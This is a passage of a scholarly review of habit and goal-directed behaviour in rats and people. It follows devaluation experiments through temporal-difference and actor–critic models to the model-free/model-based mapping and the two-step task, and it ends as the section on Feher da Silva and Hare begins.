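An animal may keep pressing a lever even though it remembers what the lever produces, because it has not learned that the outcome is now worth less. *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation* (Lopez and Paredes-Olay, 1999) describes how Balleine discovered this in 1992. Balleine trained hungry rats to press for food pellets and tested them when they were full. They pressed less only if they had previously eaten the pellets while full. Likewise, rats that learned to press while full did not press more when hungry unless they had already eaten that food while hungry.

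Dickinson and Balleine called the missing step incentive learning: finding out by direct experience how good an outcome is in a particular bodily state. A rat does not learn from hunger alone that a certain food is especially worth working for.

The food in Balleine's experiment arrived behind a hinged flap, in a recess called the magazine. Pushing the flap also led to food, but when the rats' hunger changed, they immediately adjusted how often they pushed it, without first having to taste the food in the new state. Rats trained hungry and tested full kept pressing the lever but seldom pushed the flap. The same rats would therefore have looked habitual if Balleine had measured only lever pressing, and goal-directed if only flap pushing had been measured.

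Lopez and Paredes-Olay repeated the lever result with thirst. Their 28 rats drank a sweet or starchy solution in cages without levers, some when thirsty and some when not. All of them then learned to press for the solution when they were not thirsty. In an extinction test, thirst increased pressing only in rats that had drunk the solution while thirsty. When the lever began to deliver the solution again, both groups of thirsty rats pressed equally fast, so the solution was just as rewarding to both. During the extinction test, the rats that had not drunk it while thirsty did not know how rewarding it would be.

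Drinking in a cage without a lever should not change a pure stimulus–response association, because the rat cannot make the response there. Since it did change how much the rats later pressed, they must have known something about the outcome of pressing. Insensitivity to a change in hunger or thirst is therefore evidence of a habit only if the animal has had a chance to learn the outcome's new value. Feeding an animal a food until it is full provides that chance.

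Incentive learning can also matter when experimenters devalue food by making an animal ill. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reports experiments in which thirsty rats had to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sucrose. Some rats fell ill straight after their only session with sucrose, and others six hours later, too late to link the illness to the sucrose. The next day, in a test without sucrose, the rats with immediate illness performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, tasting the sucrose again after the illness reduced the first action but had no effect on the second.

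Balleine and colleagues conclude that a Pavlovian process governs actions close to the food, while actions further from it depend on the value the animal has experienced. One of Rescorla's results is harder to fit with this account, because his rats cut back on an action after one pairing of its food with illness, without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues reply that Rescorla's magazine had no flap, which put the lever or chain only one step from the food. They had earlier found that removing the flap made lever pressing respond directly to changes in hunger. The 1981 experiment avoided the problem because it paired food with illness several times, so the rats could taste the food after first becoming ill.

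### When a signal imitates knowledge of an action

Other experiments can lead to the opposite error, crediting an animal with relevant response–outcome knowledge that it lacks. In 1968 Krieckhaus and Wolf trained thirsty rats to press a lever for a salty drink and then made them short of salt. In a test without any drink, these rats pressed more than rats that had worked for an unsalted drink. Psychologists call the salt an irrelevant incentive because the rats did not need it during training. The rats seemed to remember what the lever had produced and to want it now that they were short of salt.

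In 1983 Dickinson and Nicholas showed that rats given a salty drink in the chamber pressed the lever more when they needed salt, whether or not pressing had earned the drink. The chamber had become a signal for salt, and this stimulus–outcome association was enough to make the rats work harder at whatever they had learned to do there. This Pavlovian–instrumental transfer looked like goal-directed action. A much later experiment found that rats in need of salt would even rush to a signal for a salt solution they had always found disgusting.

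Experimenters can guard against this by training two actions with different outcomes in the same chamber. Lopez and Paredes-Olay gave rats sucrose and a starchy drink, one while they were thirsty and the other while they were not, then taught them to press a different lever for each. When the rats were thirsty, they favoured the lever for the drink they had tried while thirsty. The chamber signalled both drinks equally, so it could not explain this preference. The free food in the 1981 experiment served a similar purpose. A sceptic could still reply, as Lewon and Domjan do about the bidirectional test, that each lever is also a stimulus and may signal its own outcome.

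### Attempts to create habits in people

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that overtraining made adults less sensitive to devaluation, as it had with Adams's rats. In 2018 de Wit and colleagues published five failed attempts to induce habits in people by overtraining. These failures were a serious problem because if repetition builds stimulus–response associations, more repetition should make behaviour more habitual.

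Many researchers measure habits in people with a slips-of-action task. Participants see one of up to six pictures and learn whether pressing the left or right key earns a particular fruit, which is worth points. The experimenter then announces that some fruits now lose points. People who have to respond quickly often press for those fruits anyway. Watson and colleagues report that these slips occur reliably but do not become more frequent with longer training.

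An average can also hide differences between individuals. In a study by Pool and colleagues, about a third of participants worked much less for a devalued food, while the other two thirds worked about equally for both foods. The group as a whole counted as goal-directed, although most participants did not adjust to the devaluation. More training did not make participants generally less sensitive to devaluation here either, but those with more worry and discontent became insensitive sooner.

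Hardwick and colleagues had more success in 2019 by limiting the time people had to think. Participants learned which of four keys to press for each of four symbols. Some stopped soon after they had mastered the task, and others did 4,000 trials over four days. The experimenters then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. People with four days of practice tended to press the old key when they had only 300 to 600 milliseconds to prepare, but chose correctly when they had more time. People with little practice did not show the same errors. Luque and colleagues found a similar effect in 2020. People were slower to respond when a change in the value of their rewards required a different response, though they rarely made the wrong one. This slowing appeared after three days of training but not after one.

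These experiments suggest that practice does strengthen a response to a stimulus, and that people can usually suppress that response if they have time. Hardwick's experiment changed which key was correct but not how much the participants wanted to be correct, so it is not a devaluation test.

Watson and colleagues suggest that these two experiments worked when others failed because several responses led to the same result, either the word "correct" or the same coloured diamond. This makes it harder to learn which response produces which outcome and may give stimulus–response associations an advantage. In the slips-of-action task, each fruit has its own response, so every trial strengthens both kinds of knowledge. People in a laboratory also know when the test begins, which may prompt them to think about what they are doing.

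### The objection to a negative definition

The failures matter more because experimenters have no direct sign of habit and infer it when devaluation doesn't change the animal's behavior. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that the animal may instead be confused, may have forgotten which action earns which food, or may fail to connect what it knows with what it wants. In each case its goal-directed control is faulty, but a habit has not necessarily replaced it.

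Watson and colleagues also point out that many animal experiments are too small to detect a real effect, so failing to find one is weak evidence that it is absent. The difference in pressing for devalued and valued food is often largest in the first few minutes of the test and shrinks as all the animals stop pressing. An experimenter who counts presses over a longer period is therefore more likely to report a habit.

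Whether an animal looks goal-directed or habitual can even depend on how experimenters devalue the food. Vandaele and colleagues tested rats that worked for grain pellets. The rats pressed less after eating their fill of pellets, which made them look goal-directed. But they looked habitual when the experimenters used illness to devalue the pellets, and under contingency degradation. These results make it hard to classify the rats' behavior as simply habitual or not.

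A more radical objection is that stimulus–response habits may not exist. De Houwer suggests that regular cinema-goers who eat stale popcorn, which psychologists had taken as a sign of habit, may do so for a purpose, because they believe that even stale popcorn completes the experience. In general, an experimenter who devalues one outcome cannot be sure that the action serves no other goal. Watson and colleagues answer with the example of someone who sets out to visit a friend at the weekend and absent-mindedly drives to work. The example is persuasive, since the driver wants nothing at work, but an anecdote cannot show what kind of association caused the mistake.

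Defenders of the associative account have better evidence from the brain. Damage to the inner part of the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, makes rats insensitive to devaluation, though this may be because the injury confuses them. But damage to the outer part makes rats sensitive when they would otherwise have been insensitive, and an injury is unlikely to cure confusion. The simplest explanation is that the outer part supports a habit that had been overriding the rats' knowledge. Balleine and Dezfouli accept that the finding fits this view but mention the possibility that habits are just faster, so that removing them gives goal-directed control time to act.

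In 1994, Colwill found more direct evidence for stimulus–response associations. Rats learned to poke their noses into a hole when a light came on and to pull a handle when a tone sounded. Both actions earned the same food. The rats also learned, without signals, to press a lever for sucrose and to pull a chain for another sugar. Colwill then rewarded nose pokes with sucrose and handle pulls with the other sugar, again without signals. In the final test, the light affected lever pressing and the tone affected chain pulling, although neither signal had accompanied those actions before.

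The light and the tone had signalled the same food, so an expectation of food could not explain their different effects. The light must have brought nose poking to mind, and nose poking was linked to the lever through sucrose. This shows that rats form stimulus-response associations, but it does not show that these associations keep an overtrained rat pressing for food it does not want. Watson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence beyond this experiment and a similar one in people.

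They propose measuring how sensitive each individual is to devaluation, rather than sorting groups into two categories, and using statistics that can weigh evidence for the absence of an effect. They also call for researchers to look for positive signs of habit, such as fast and uniform movement. These signs feature in theories that treat habits as fixed sequences of actions or as the product of repetition alone.

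A positive test of habit is hard to design, as an experiment by van Elzelingen and colleagues illustrates. For ten weeks, rats pressed a "seeking" lever, which made a "taking" lever appear, and then pressed the taking lever for a pellet. Devaluation did not reduce presses on the seeking lever. Once a week, the experimenters presented both levers together. At first the rats mostly chose the taking lever, which was closer to the food, but over the weeks they increasingly chose the seeking lever, which the experimenters interpreted as a growing habit. Watson and colleagues note that the rats still checked for food more often after pressing the taking lever than after pressing the seeking lever, so they may have known how the levers worked and pressed the seeking lever as the first step towards a pellet.

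## How reinforcement learning theory merged the distinctions, 1980s to 2005

In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto were writing programs that learned from reward. They borrowed ideas from the psychology of conditioning and gave psychologists a new theory of Pavlovian learning, in which an animal learns to predict reward. In 2005, three neuroscientists also used reinforcement learning theory to explain habits. Both theories relied on model-free algorithms, and many readers came to treat Pavlovian learning, habits and model-free computation as the same thing.

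### Pavlovian conditioning as prediction

Sutton and Barto built on Rescorla and Wagner's 1972 model, which was meant to explain a result called blocking. A rabbit first learns that a tone comes before a puff of air to its eye, and it closes its inner eyelid when it hears the tone. The experimenter then plays the tone and shows a light together before each puff. When the light later appears alone, the rabbit barely responds, although the light has come before the puff many times.

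Rescorla and Wagner proposed that an animal learns only when something surprises it. In their model each signal has a strength, and the strengths of all the signals present add up to a prediction. After each trial these strengths change in proportion to the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what the animal predicted. The tone already predicts the puff when the light first appears, so there is almost no error and the light gains almost no strength.

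The model treats a trial as a single event, so it cannot explain what happens when one signal leads to another. Pavlov described a dog that had learned to salivate at the sound of a metronome. An assistant then showed the dog a black square just before the metronome sounded. After ten such trials, the dog salivated at the square, though food had never followed it.

Sutton and Barto's answer was temporal-difference learning. Let *V*(*s*) be the total future reward that an animal predicts when it is in state *s*, and suppose that it then receives a reward *r* and finds itself in a new state *s*′. Barto (1995), in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia*, explains that correct predictions at neighbouring moments have to agree with each other. *V*(*s*) should equal *r* + *γV*(*s*′), where *γ* is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the two sides differ, the animal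 corrects its earlier prediction:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *α*[*r* + *γV*(*s*′) − *V*(*s*)]

The arrow means that the right-hand side replaces the old value, and *α* sets the size of the correction. The part in square brackets is the temporal-difference error.

Suppose a tone always leads to a light, and the light to food worth 1. Let *α* be 0.5 and *γ* be 1, and let the values of the tone and the light both start at 0. On the first trial the food is unexpected, so the light's value rises to 0.5, while the tone's value stays at 0. On the second trial the light already has a value of 0.5 when it appears, so the tone's value rises to 0.25. The food then raises the light's value to 0.75. After the third trial the values are 0.5 for the tone and 0.875 for the light, and with more trials both approach 1.

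A later guess can be used to correct an earlier one because it takes account of one more observed reward. Barto compares this to the blind being led by "the slightly less blind". Sutton (1988) traces the idea to a checkers program that Samuel described in 1959, where it had already worked. The program compared its evaluations of successive positions and used the difference to adjust the earlier evaluation.

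Temporal-difference learning explains the black square, since the metronome has its own value, some of which can transfer to whatever comes before it. The theory also predicted, before anyone had observed it, that if the added light in a blocking experiment started earlier than the tone, the light would gain strength after all and the tone would lose some. Kehoe and colleagues confirmed this in rabbits in 1987.

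The equation contains no actions. This suits a Pavlovian experiment, where the animal's actions do not affect the outcome, but the theory needs a further rule to turn a prediction into a response, such as salivating or closing an eyelid. *V*(*s*) also leaves out the identity of the outcome, because the calculation does not need it. No experiment had shown that Pavlovian learners fail to store the outcome's identity, and specific transfer suggests that they do.

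### One error for two learners

An animal in an instrumental experiment has to choose actions as well as predict rewards. Often it takes several actions before the reward arrives, which makes it hard to tell which of them produced it. A monkey may reach out, pick up a piece of food and put it in its mouth before tasting it. Barto, Sutton and Anderson addressed this problem in 1983 with a program that learned to balance a pole. In their design, called the actor–critic, the critic predicts reward and the actor chooses actions.

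If *δ* stands for the temporal-difference error, the two parts learn as follows:

*V*(*s*) ← *V*(*s*) + *αδ*

*H*(*s*, *a*) ← *H*(*s*, *a*) + *ηδ*

Here *H*(*s*, *a*) is the strength of the actor's tendency to take action *a* in state *s*, and *η* is the actor's learning rate. The update changes only the tendency for the action just taken. When the outcome is better than the critic predicted, *δ* is positive and the actor becomes more likely to repeat that action in that state.

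In Barto's example, the first time the monkey happens to complete the sequence, the taste of food produces an error of 1. This strengthens the last movement and raises the value of the situation just before it, when the food was in the monkey's hand. On the next success, having the food in hand itself produces a positive error, which strengthens the movement that led there, while the taste produces a smaller error than before. The error moves back in this way towards the start of the sequence, and disappears once the critic's predictions are correct. Schultz had seen a similar shift in the activity of dopamine cells in monkeys, and Barto suggested that these cells might train both a critic and an actor in the brain.

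The critic and the actor follow almost the same rule, except that the critic uses a record of the situation the animal was in, while the actor also uses a record of what the animal did there. This resembles the difference between a Pavlovian and an instrumental contingency, and the critic's rule is the one Sutton and Barto had used to model Pavlovian conditioning. Their textbook, the standard one on reinforcement learning, matches Pavlovian conditioning with algorithms for prediction and instrumental conditioning with algorithms for control, which improve a policy. They call the match "a convenient first approximation", because Pavlovian conditioning also produces actions and most experiments probably involve both kinds of learning.

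The match is only approximate, because the critic also learns when the contingency is instrumental, as it is when the monkey feeds itself. A critic therefore does not model just one type of experiment. Barto also warns against equating the actor with a whole animal, which probably contains many such learners, only some of which directly control its movements.

Prediction can also be model-based. Barto, Sutton and Watkins note that an agent with an accurate model of its surroundings can solve problems with delayed rewards by dynamic programming, which calculates values from the model. They show that a learning rule like the critic's fits into the same mathematical framework. An animal could therefore predict reward with or without a model, although the best-known theory of Pavlovian conditioning does not use one.

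### Dayan's warning

By 2001 the actor–critic was the standard account of how dopamine contributes to learning. Dayan, in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, argued that it did not fit what psychologists had found about hunger, thirst and other needs. In the standard account, hunger can be part of an animal's state, but it can affect behaviour only through learning. The animal has to experience the consequences of its actions while hungry before it has useful stored values for that state.

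Berridge and Schulkin had published a result in 1989 that contradicts this. Their rats drank a sugar solution and a salt solution, one with a bitter taste added and the other with a sour taste. The experimenters then made the rats severely short of salt for the first time in their lives and offered them both tastes in plain water. The rats preferred the taste that had come with salt and showed signs of enjoying it, although they had disliked it before. They had never tasted it while they needed salt, so they could not have learned a new value for it.

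Dayan saw a similar problem in experiments where rats performed two actions in sequence to get food. Fullness, like illness, immediately reduced the action nearer the food, but it reduced the earlier action only after the rats had eaten the food in their new state. If a Pavlovian process controls the nearer action, as Dickinson and Balleine had proposed, then the Pavlovian system adjusted immediately to the food's lower value, while the instrumental system had to learn about it. Under the merged view, one would expect the opposite.

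In Dayan's own model, each signal has two sources of value. One is a learned value like the critic's, and the other is a built-in system that evaluates food according to the animal's present needs. A signal engages this system by standing in for the food it predicts, so a change in hunger immediately alters part of the signal's value. Dayan even supposed that when long training turns an action into a habit, the action comes under Pavlovian control and so becomes directly sensitive to devaluation. That is almost the reverse of what "habit" means in the devaluation test, and Dayan conceded in a footnote that experiments had not settled the matter.

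Dayan concluded that neither the Pavlovian nor the instrumental system "maps cleanly" onto standard reinforcement learning. The Pavlovian system did more than learn cached predictions, and instrumental choice seemed to draw on some knowledge of the outcome of each action.

### Caching and searching

Four years later, Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed a mapping that did become standard. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* identified habits with cached values and goal-directed actions with a search through a model. Unlike the textbook pairing, this mapping divided instrumental behaviour in two.

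They describe the usual lever experiment as a small tree of possibilities. A rat that presses the lever reaches a state in which a pellet is waiting, and if it then enters the food magazine it gets the pellet. If it enters the magazine first, it gets nothing. The caching system stores one number for each action in each state. The tree system stores which state follows which action and how good each final outcome is, and it works out the value of an action when it needs it:

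*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

*Q*(*s*, *a*) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s*, and *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the probability that state *s*′ will follow. For each state that might follow, the tree system multiplies the value of the best action *a*′ available there (the "max") by the state's probability. It then adds up the results. At the end of a branch, where no actions remain, the system uses the value of the outcome itself.

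Reinforcement learning models usually map a state directly to a reward. In *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) instead map a state to an outcome, such as a pellet, and then map the outcome to its current value. The middle step matters for devaluation because, without it, a rat could know where each action leads and still be unable to use the information that pellets have lost their value.

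### The lever and the chain

Suppose a hungry rat can press a lever, which yields a pellet with probability 0.8, or pull a chain, which yields sugar water with probability 0.5. Both foods are worth 1 to the rat. With enough experience, the caching system's running averages settle near 0.8 for the lever and 0.5 for the chain. The tree system arrives at the same values by multiplying each probability by the food's worth. At this point nobody could tell from the rat's choices which system it was using.

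The experimenter now takes the lever and chain away and makes the pellets worthless to the rat. The tree system multiplies 0.8 by 0 and gets 0 for the lever, while the chain stays at 0.5. The caching system cannot connect the pellets' new value with the number it has stored for pressing the lever.

| | Value of lever | Value of chain | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached, before devaluation | 0.8 | 0.5 | Lever |
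| Computed, before devaluation | 0.8 | 0.5 | Lever |
| Cached, after devaluation | 0.8 | 0.5 | Lever |
| Computed, after devaluation | 0 | 0.5 | Chain |

Daw and colleagues assume that animals usually, but not always, take the better action. In their model, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power *βQ*, where *Q* is the action's value and *β* sets how strongly the animal favours higher values. If *β* is 5, a rat that relies on the caching system presses the lever on about 82% of its choices both before and after devaluation, while a rat that relies on the tree system drops from 82% to about 8%.

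These figures apply only at the start of the test, because the test delivers no food and the cached values soon begin to change. With a learning rate of 0.1, each unrewarded press removes a tenth of the lever's cached value, so five presses lower it from 0.8 to about 0.47, below the chain's 0.5. The rat would then begin to favour the chain without any planning, but it would do the same if its pellets had not been devalued. The evidence for planning is therefore the difference in pressing between rats with devalued food and rats with valued food, not a fall in pressing alone.

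### Which system controls the action

To explain which system an animal follows when the two disagree, Daw and colleagues propose that each system tracks how uncertain its estimates are, and that for each action the brain uses the estimate with the lower variance. This uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of an action's value, not from randomness in the rewards. A rat that has pressed a lever thousands of times may be quite sure that 80% of presses are rewarded, though it cannot predict whether the next one will be.

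Early in training, the tree system's estimates are more certain because it makes better use of limited experience. If the rat finds a pellet in the magazine, the tree system can immediately update the value of every action that leads there. The caching system updates values one step at a time, as in the example of the tone and the light, so it needs more trials before the value of pressing the lever changes.

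Both systems become more certain with training, but neither becomes perfectly certain. Daw and colleagues assume that the world may change, so old experience gradually loses its relevance. They also assume that searching a tree introduces errors, because a brain cannot follow every branch, and that these errors build up with each step of the search. Looking up a cached value involves no search, so the caching system can end up more certain than the tree-search system about an action several steps from the food.

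They simulated the lever task 250 times. The tree system controlled lever pressing at first. After more training the caching system took over, and devaluing the food no longer affected pressing, as Adams had reported in rats. Entering the magazine is one step closer to the food and needs less search, and the tree system kept control of it throughout.

The simulated rats also stayed sensitive to devaluation if they had two actions that earned two different foods. The same amount of experience has to cover more states and actions, so the rat remains in a state similar to early training. By this reasoning, the rat with the lever and the chain should switch to the chain even after long practice. Perez and Dickinson instead attribute the effect of choice to the rat's continuing experience of periods with neither pressing nor food. The simulations cannot be used to choose between these explanations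 because they consist of separate trials, so they have no rates of pressing and cannot represent the difference between ratio and interval schedules.

Dickinson and Balleine's account of incentive learning held that a rat must taste a food while in its new bodily state to learn what the food is now worth. Daw and colleagues suggest instead that tasting mainly makes the tree system's existing estimates more certain, which allows that system to take control from the caching system. The two accounts make different predictions for a rat whose caching system no longer works. According to Daw and colleagues, this rat should adjust without tasting the food first, because nothing would compete with the tree system.

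### The case for the mapping

Temporal-difference learning fails devaluation tests as a by-product of storing totals of expected future reward. Storing these totals spares the agent a long search, so the theory gives a reason for habits to exist. An animal behaves sensibly when it relies on cached values that are more accurate than those it could compute by searching. Daw and colleagues stress that both systems pursue the same ends, in contrast to economic theories in which an impulsive system interferes with a rational one. On their account, a rat that keeps working for a devalued reward is following a reasonable strategy that fails in an unusual test.

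The theory also explains more than the associations it replaced. Daw and colleagues point out that it is hard to say what a response–outcome association would be when several actions and outcomes follow one another or overlap. A tree of states can easily represent such cases. The theory also uses a single principle, relative uncertainty, to explain the effects of training, choice, distance from the food and tasting it, which psychologists had explained separately.

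Experiments on the brain support the division into two systems. Dolan and Dayan report that rats with damage to the prelimbic area of the frontal cortex did not respond to devaluation even after brief training, whereas rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic area responded to it even after long training. Each system seems able to take over when the other is disabled. Daw and colleagues add that rats do not form habits if they lose the dopamine supply to the outer part of the dorsal striatum. Dopamine also appears to carry the temporal-difference error, so the theory connects the failure to form habits with the loss of the signal that would have trained them.

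Daw and colleagues predicted that each system would keep evaluating actions even when the other controlled behaviour. Wunderlich and colleagues later found something close to this in people. Their participants practised choosing between certain pairs of options until the pairs were very familiar, and also learned to plan through a three-step tree of decisions. In the scanner, they sometimes had to choose between a familiar pair and part of the tree. Whichever they chose, activity in the caudate, part of the striatum, tracked the planned values, and activity in the putamen, another part, tracked the cached ones. Dolan and Dayan also report a less tidy result from Simon and Daw, who had people find their way through a maze whose doors kept changing. Activity in parts of the putamen tracked values that only a planner could have computed.

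The evidence has weak points. Other laboratories have not always found that overtraining makes rats insensitive to devaluation. As Daw and colleagues acknowledge, the finding that magazine entry stays goal-directed was statistically significant only when the experimenters pooled rats with different brain lesions. They also mention that the infralimbic area might settle the competition between the systems rather than take part in habits itself. Above all, the lesions show that something in the outer striatum keeps a rat pressing, but not that it is a cached value, because a stimulus–response association there would have the same effect.

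### How an explanation became a definition

In their chapter, Daw and colleagues use "habitual" in the test sense, for behaviour that devaluation does not change, and propose caching as the explanation. They remark that psychologists had a "somewhat subtly different" idea of what each system represents. Unlike a stimulus–response association, which has only a strength, a cached value is an estimate of reward that can be too high or too low.

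The theory that habits are model-free can be tested, because a rat may also keep responding after devaluation for reasons unrelated to cached values. Once "habit" is defined as "model-free", researchers are likely to overlook those reasons and take every failed devaluation test as evidence of a cached value.

Later authors often wrote as if it were settled that habits are model-free and goal-directed actions are model-based. Sutton and Barto begin their textbook's section on habits by saying that the difference between model-free and model-based algorithms "corresponds to the distinction psychologists make between habitual and goal-directed control". They are more careful about the experiments, and note that planning is "not the only possible way to explain" the 1981 result. They also mention that a model-free agent may store only a policy, without values. *Model-based learning protects against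 forming habits* describes the two kinds of algorithm as formal and more general versions of the older associations. O'Doherty and colleagues treat habitual and model-free control as the same when they refer to "the habitual or model-free system".

The change affected how researchers described their measurements. Dolan and Dayan discuss an experiment in which de Wit and colleagues lowered people's dopamine levels through their diet and found that they made more slips in a slips-of-action task. Dolan and Dayan present the task as a way to assess the balance of model-based and model-free control. But the task counts responses for devalued outcomes, and researchers can draw conclusions about algorithms from that count only by mapping habits onto model-free control and goal-directed actions onto model-based control.

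Pavlovian learning also came to be linked with model-free learning, but for a different reason. The textbook paired it with prediction, and the usual algorithm for prediction, temporal-difference learning, is model-free. This made it easy to suppose that a Pavlovian response must be model-free or, since habits were now classed as model-free too, even that it is a sort of habit. No experiment had shown either. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy*, a recent article for clinicians, introduces Pavlovian conditioning under the heading of model-free reinforcement learning.

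Daw and colleagues had not drawn this conclusion. They wrote in 2005 that Pavlovian predictions might come from both the cache and the tree, and their chapter notes that some Pavlovian responses change as soon as an animal's needs do, while others do not. They lacked the space to develop the idea, and hardly anyone else developed it for some years. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* quotes Dayan and Niv's complaint that Pavlovian values still had no theory as well developed as the one for instrumental values.

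## Why behaviour alone does not identify the algorithm, from 2011

A devaluation test usually changes an outcome's value only once. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the two-step task, in which model-free and model-based learners would choose differently dozens of times in one session. The task became a popular way to measure the two kinds of control in people.

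### The two-step task

At the first stage of each trial, the participant chooses between two symbols, A and B. Symbol A leads to a pink screen 70% of the time and a blue screen 30% of the time. For symbol B, these percentages are reversed. A move to the more likely screen is called a common transition, and a move to the less likely screen is called a rare transition.

Each of the two second-stage screens offers two more symbols, and each of these four symbols has its own chance of paying money. These chances change slowly, so participants have to keep learning, but the transition probabilities stay the same.

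Suppose someone chooses A, lands on the blue screen through a rare transition and wins money. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A led to a reward. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, because B usually leads to the blue screen.

For example, suppose that the best symbol on each screen was worth 0.5 before this trial, and that the win raises the blue screen's value to 0.75. A model-based learner multiplies each screen's value by the chance of reaching it:

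*Q*(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

*Q*(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

A simple model-free learner raises its stored value for A from 0.5 to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5. The two learners disagree only after rare transitions:

| Last trial | Model-free learner tends to | Model-based learner tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat the first choice | Repeat the first choice |
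| Rare transition, reward | Repeat the first choice | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat the first choice |

Seventeen people did about 200 trials each. They were more likely to repeat a first choice that had ended in a reward, as a model-free learner would be. But the effect of a reward also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which a purely model-free learner would ignore. Daw and colleagues therefore fitted a hybrid model to each person's choices:

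*Q* = *w* *Q*<sub>MB</sub> + (1 − *w*) *Q*<sub>MF</sub>

Here *Q*<sub>MB</sub> and *Q*<sub>MF</sub> are the values that a model-based and a model-free learner would give to an action, and *w* is the weight on the model-based value. The median weight was 0.39. Participants varied a good deal, and only seven of the 17 clearly showed both patterns.

### Two-step scores and devaluation

Many researchers took the model-free part of this mixture as a measure of habit. *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, for example, describes its version of the task as designed to measure "habitual versus goal-directed decision-making". But no outcome loses its value in the two-step task, so to justify this interpretation, researchers had to give the same people both this task and a devaluation test.

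Friedel, Koch and colleagues (2014), in *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, gave 18 men both a devaluation test and the two-step task, and 13 provided usable results on both. In the devaluation test, the men learned to choose symbols that brought them chocolate milk or tomato juice. They then ate chocolate pudding or tomato soup until they wanted no more, and chose again without receiving either drink. Men who made more model-based choices in the two-step task also shifted their choices further away from the devalued drink. The rank correlation was 0.71, which is strong but based on very few people. The men's model-free scores were unrelated to their response to devaluation.

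*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* reports the same pattern in two larger experiments. In the first, 90 people played one two-step game for gold coins and another for silver ones. After 200 trials they learned that the container for one colour was full, so further coins of that colour would earn them nothing. Each choice cost a cent, so a goal-directed player should have stopped playing for those coins. As in a test with rats, the players no longer saw the results of their choices. Those who had made more model-based choices during training were better at stopping. The model-free score, which measures the influence of past rewards on choices, did not predict whether they stopped.

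In this experiment, the colour of the screen's border showed which coins were at stake, so a player could have worked out when to stop from the instructions alone. In the second experiment, 95 people played a single game in which one second-stage screen paid gold and the other silver. The experimenters made one coin much easier to win for 50 trials, and most players came to prefer the symbol leading to it. The experimenters then devalued that coin. To adjust, players had to use what they had learned about where each symbol led. Again, only the model-based score, not the model-free score, predicted who adjusted.

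In *Slips of Action and Sequential Decisions*, Sjoerds, Dietrich and colleagues (2016) compared the two-step task with the slips-of-action task. *Investigating the balance between goal-directed and habitual control* summarises their result as a moderate correlation for model-based control and none for model-free control.

These studies support only half of the mapping between algorithms and behaviour. People who use a model in one task tend to adjust to devaluation in another, but a high model-free score does not identify people who form habits. Friedel and colleagues suggest that their devaluation test involved too little training to produce habits, and that the drifting rewards in the two-step task may also discourage them. *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control*, a study of 33 people, found that training on the two-step task did little to shift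 the balance, whereas one would expect a measure of habit to rise with repetition.

### Model-free learners that look model-based

A learner may also produce the model-based pattern in the two-step task without planning, a problem that comparing the task with other tests cannot reveal. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) showed this by simulating several kinds of learner.

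Akam and colleagues first noted that planning hardly improves the win rate in the original task. The best model-based learner they could construct won on 55.7% of trials, a simple model-free learner on 55.8%, and random choice on 50%. An animal would have little reason to plan, so researchers adapting the task for animals were making its rewards more predictable. In the version that Akam and colleagues simulated, common transitions occur on 80% of trials and each screen has only one option. One screen gives a reward on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap every 50 trials. The model-based learner now wins on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

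In this version, a purely model-free learner showed the pattern that researchers take as a sign of planning, although it ignored transitions. When the learner strongly preferred one symbol before a trial, that symbol was usually the right one. Choosing the right symbol makes it more likely that a trial will combine a common transition with a reward, or a rare transition with no reward. After either outcome, the learner tended to repeat its choice because it had already preferred that symbol, but the data looked as if it had taken the transition into account. Researchers can correct for this by including in their analysis whether each choice was the right one at the time. This correction removed the false sign of planning.

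The correction doesn't work for a learner that represents its situation differently. Akam and colleagues simulated one that used the result of the last trial as a signal. It distinguished four situations, based on which screen it had just seen and whether it had been rewarded there, and learned separate values for A and B in each. It learned to choose A after a reward on the pink screen and B after a reward on the blue one, and the opposite after no reward. It therefore switched after a rewarded rare transition, as a planner would, but its rule is close to a stimulus–response habit in which the stimulus is a reward on a particular screen.

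This learner can be distinguished from a planner because only the last trial affects its choice, whereas a planner's choices reflect several recent trials. A more sophisticated learner used all its recent rewards to infer which screen was currently better, then followed a fixed rule, such as choosing A when pink was better. It won about as often as the planner and behaved almost identically. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart by fitting each algorithm to the simulated choices, but their simulated sessions lasted 10,000 trials, about 50 times as long as a typical human session.

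The last learner has a model of sorts, since it represents a hidden fact about the world, but Akam and colleagues do not count it as model-based because it never predicts which screen will follow its choice. They doubt that such strategies explain most of the human results, because people do few trials and are told beforehand how the task works. Laboratory animals train for much longer and have to discover the rules themselves, so the risk of mistaking these strategies for model-based control is greatest in the animal experiments, for which researchers had redesigned the task.

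### Model-based learners that look model-free

Model-based planning can also be mistaken for model-free learning. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2020) argues that the apparently model-free part of people's choices may come from planning with a wrong model of the task.

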